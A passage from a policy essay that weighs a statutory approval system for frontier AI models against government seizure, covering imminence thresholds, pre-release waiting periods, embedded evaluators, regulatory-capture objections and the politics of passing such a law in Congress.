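Ackerman unfairly mocks the October threshold as permission to kill up to 50 people, since other laws would still apply to a company that harmed fewer. The word "imminent" is a bigger problem. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20 percent chance that Larkfield's next model, still in training, will help someone cause $3 billion of damage within a year. A judge might well find this threat serious but not imminent. Under the November principles, the government could stop the training, but Larkfield would know less in advance about what counts as an unacceptable risk.

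Amodei also proposes a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build its successors. He wants evaluators embedded in every leading company. Anthropic has voluntarily started doing both, including a 14-day wait for its own new models.

For safety purposes, a law like this would work better than seizure. It would apply to all the leading American companies, leave their staff and shares alone, and let them challenge decisions in court. A clear statute would also avoid the doubts about using DPA allocation to stop a training run. It would not affect labs in China, so Amodei would combine it with export controls on chips and better protection for model weights.

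But an approval system would not give the military a model in an emergency, decide whether the military may use AI for surveillance, or share the profits with the public. Congress would need separate laws for those. The system could also be abused. An official who can block Larkfield's next release can hint that approval would come faster if the company dropped its usage limits. To make that harder, the law would need deadlines, published reasons and a decision-maker outside the department that wants to buy the model.

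David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," meaning that a leading company was seeking rules that favor it. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford tests and lawyers that a small competitor can't. Limiting the rules to the most advanced models would protect most small companies, but not one about to catch up with the leaders.

The administration has preferred a voluntary approach. In September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A voluntary accord is a poor substitute for the power to block a dangerous model, because a company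 can leave the accord just when its model becomes dangerous.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's legislative proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told Newsweek he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass, so Democrats would need enough Republican votes to override the veto.
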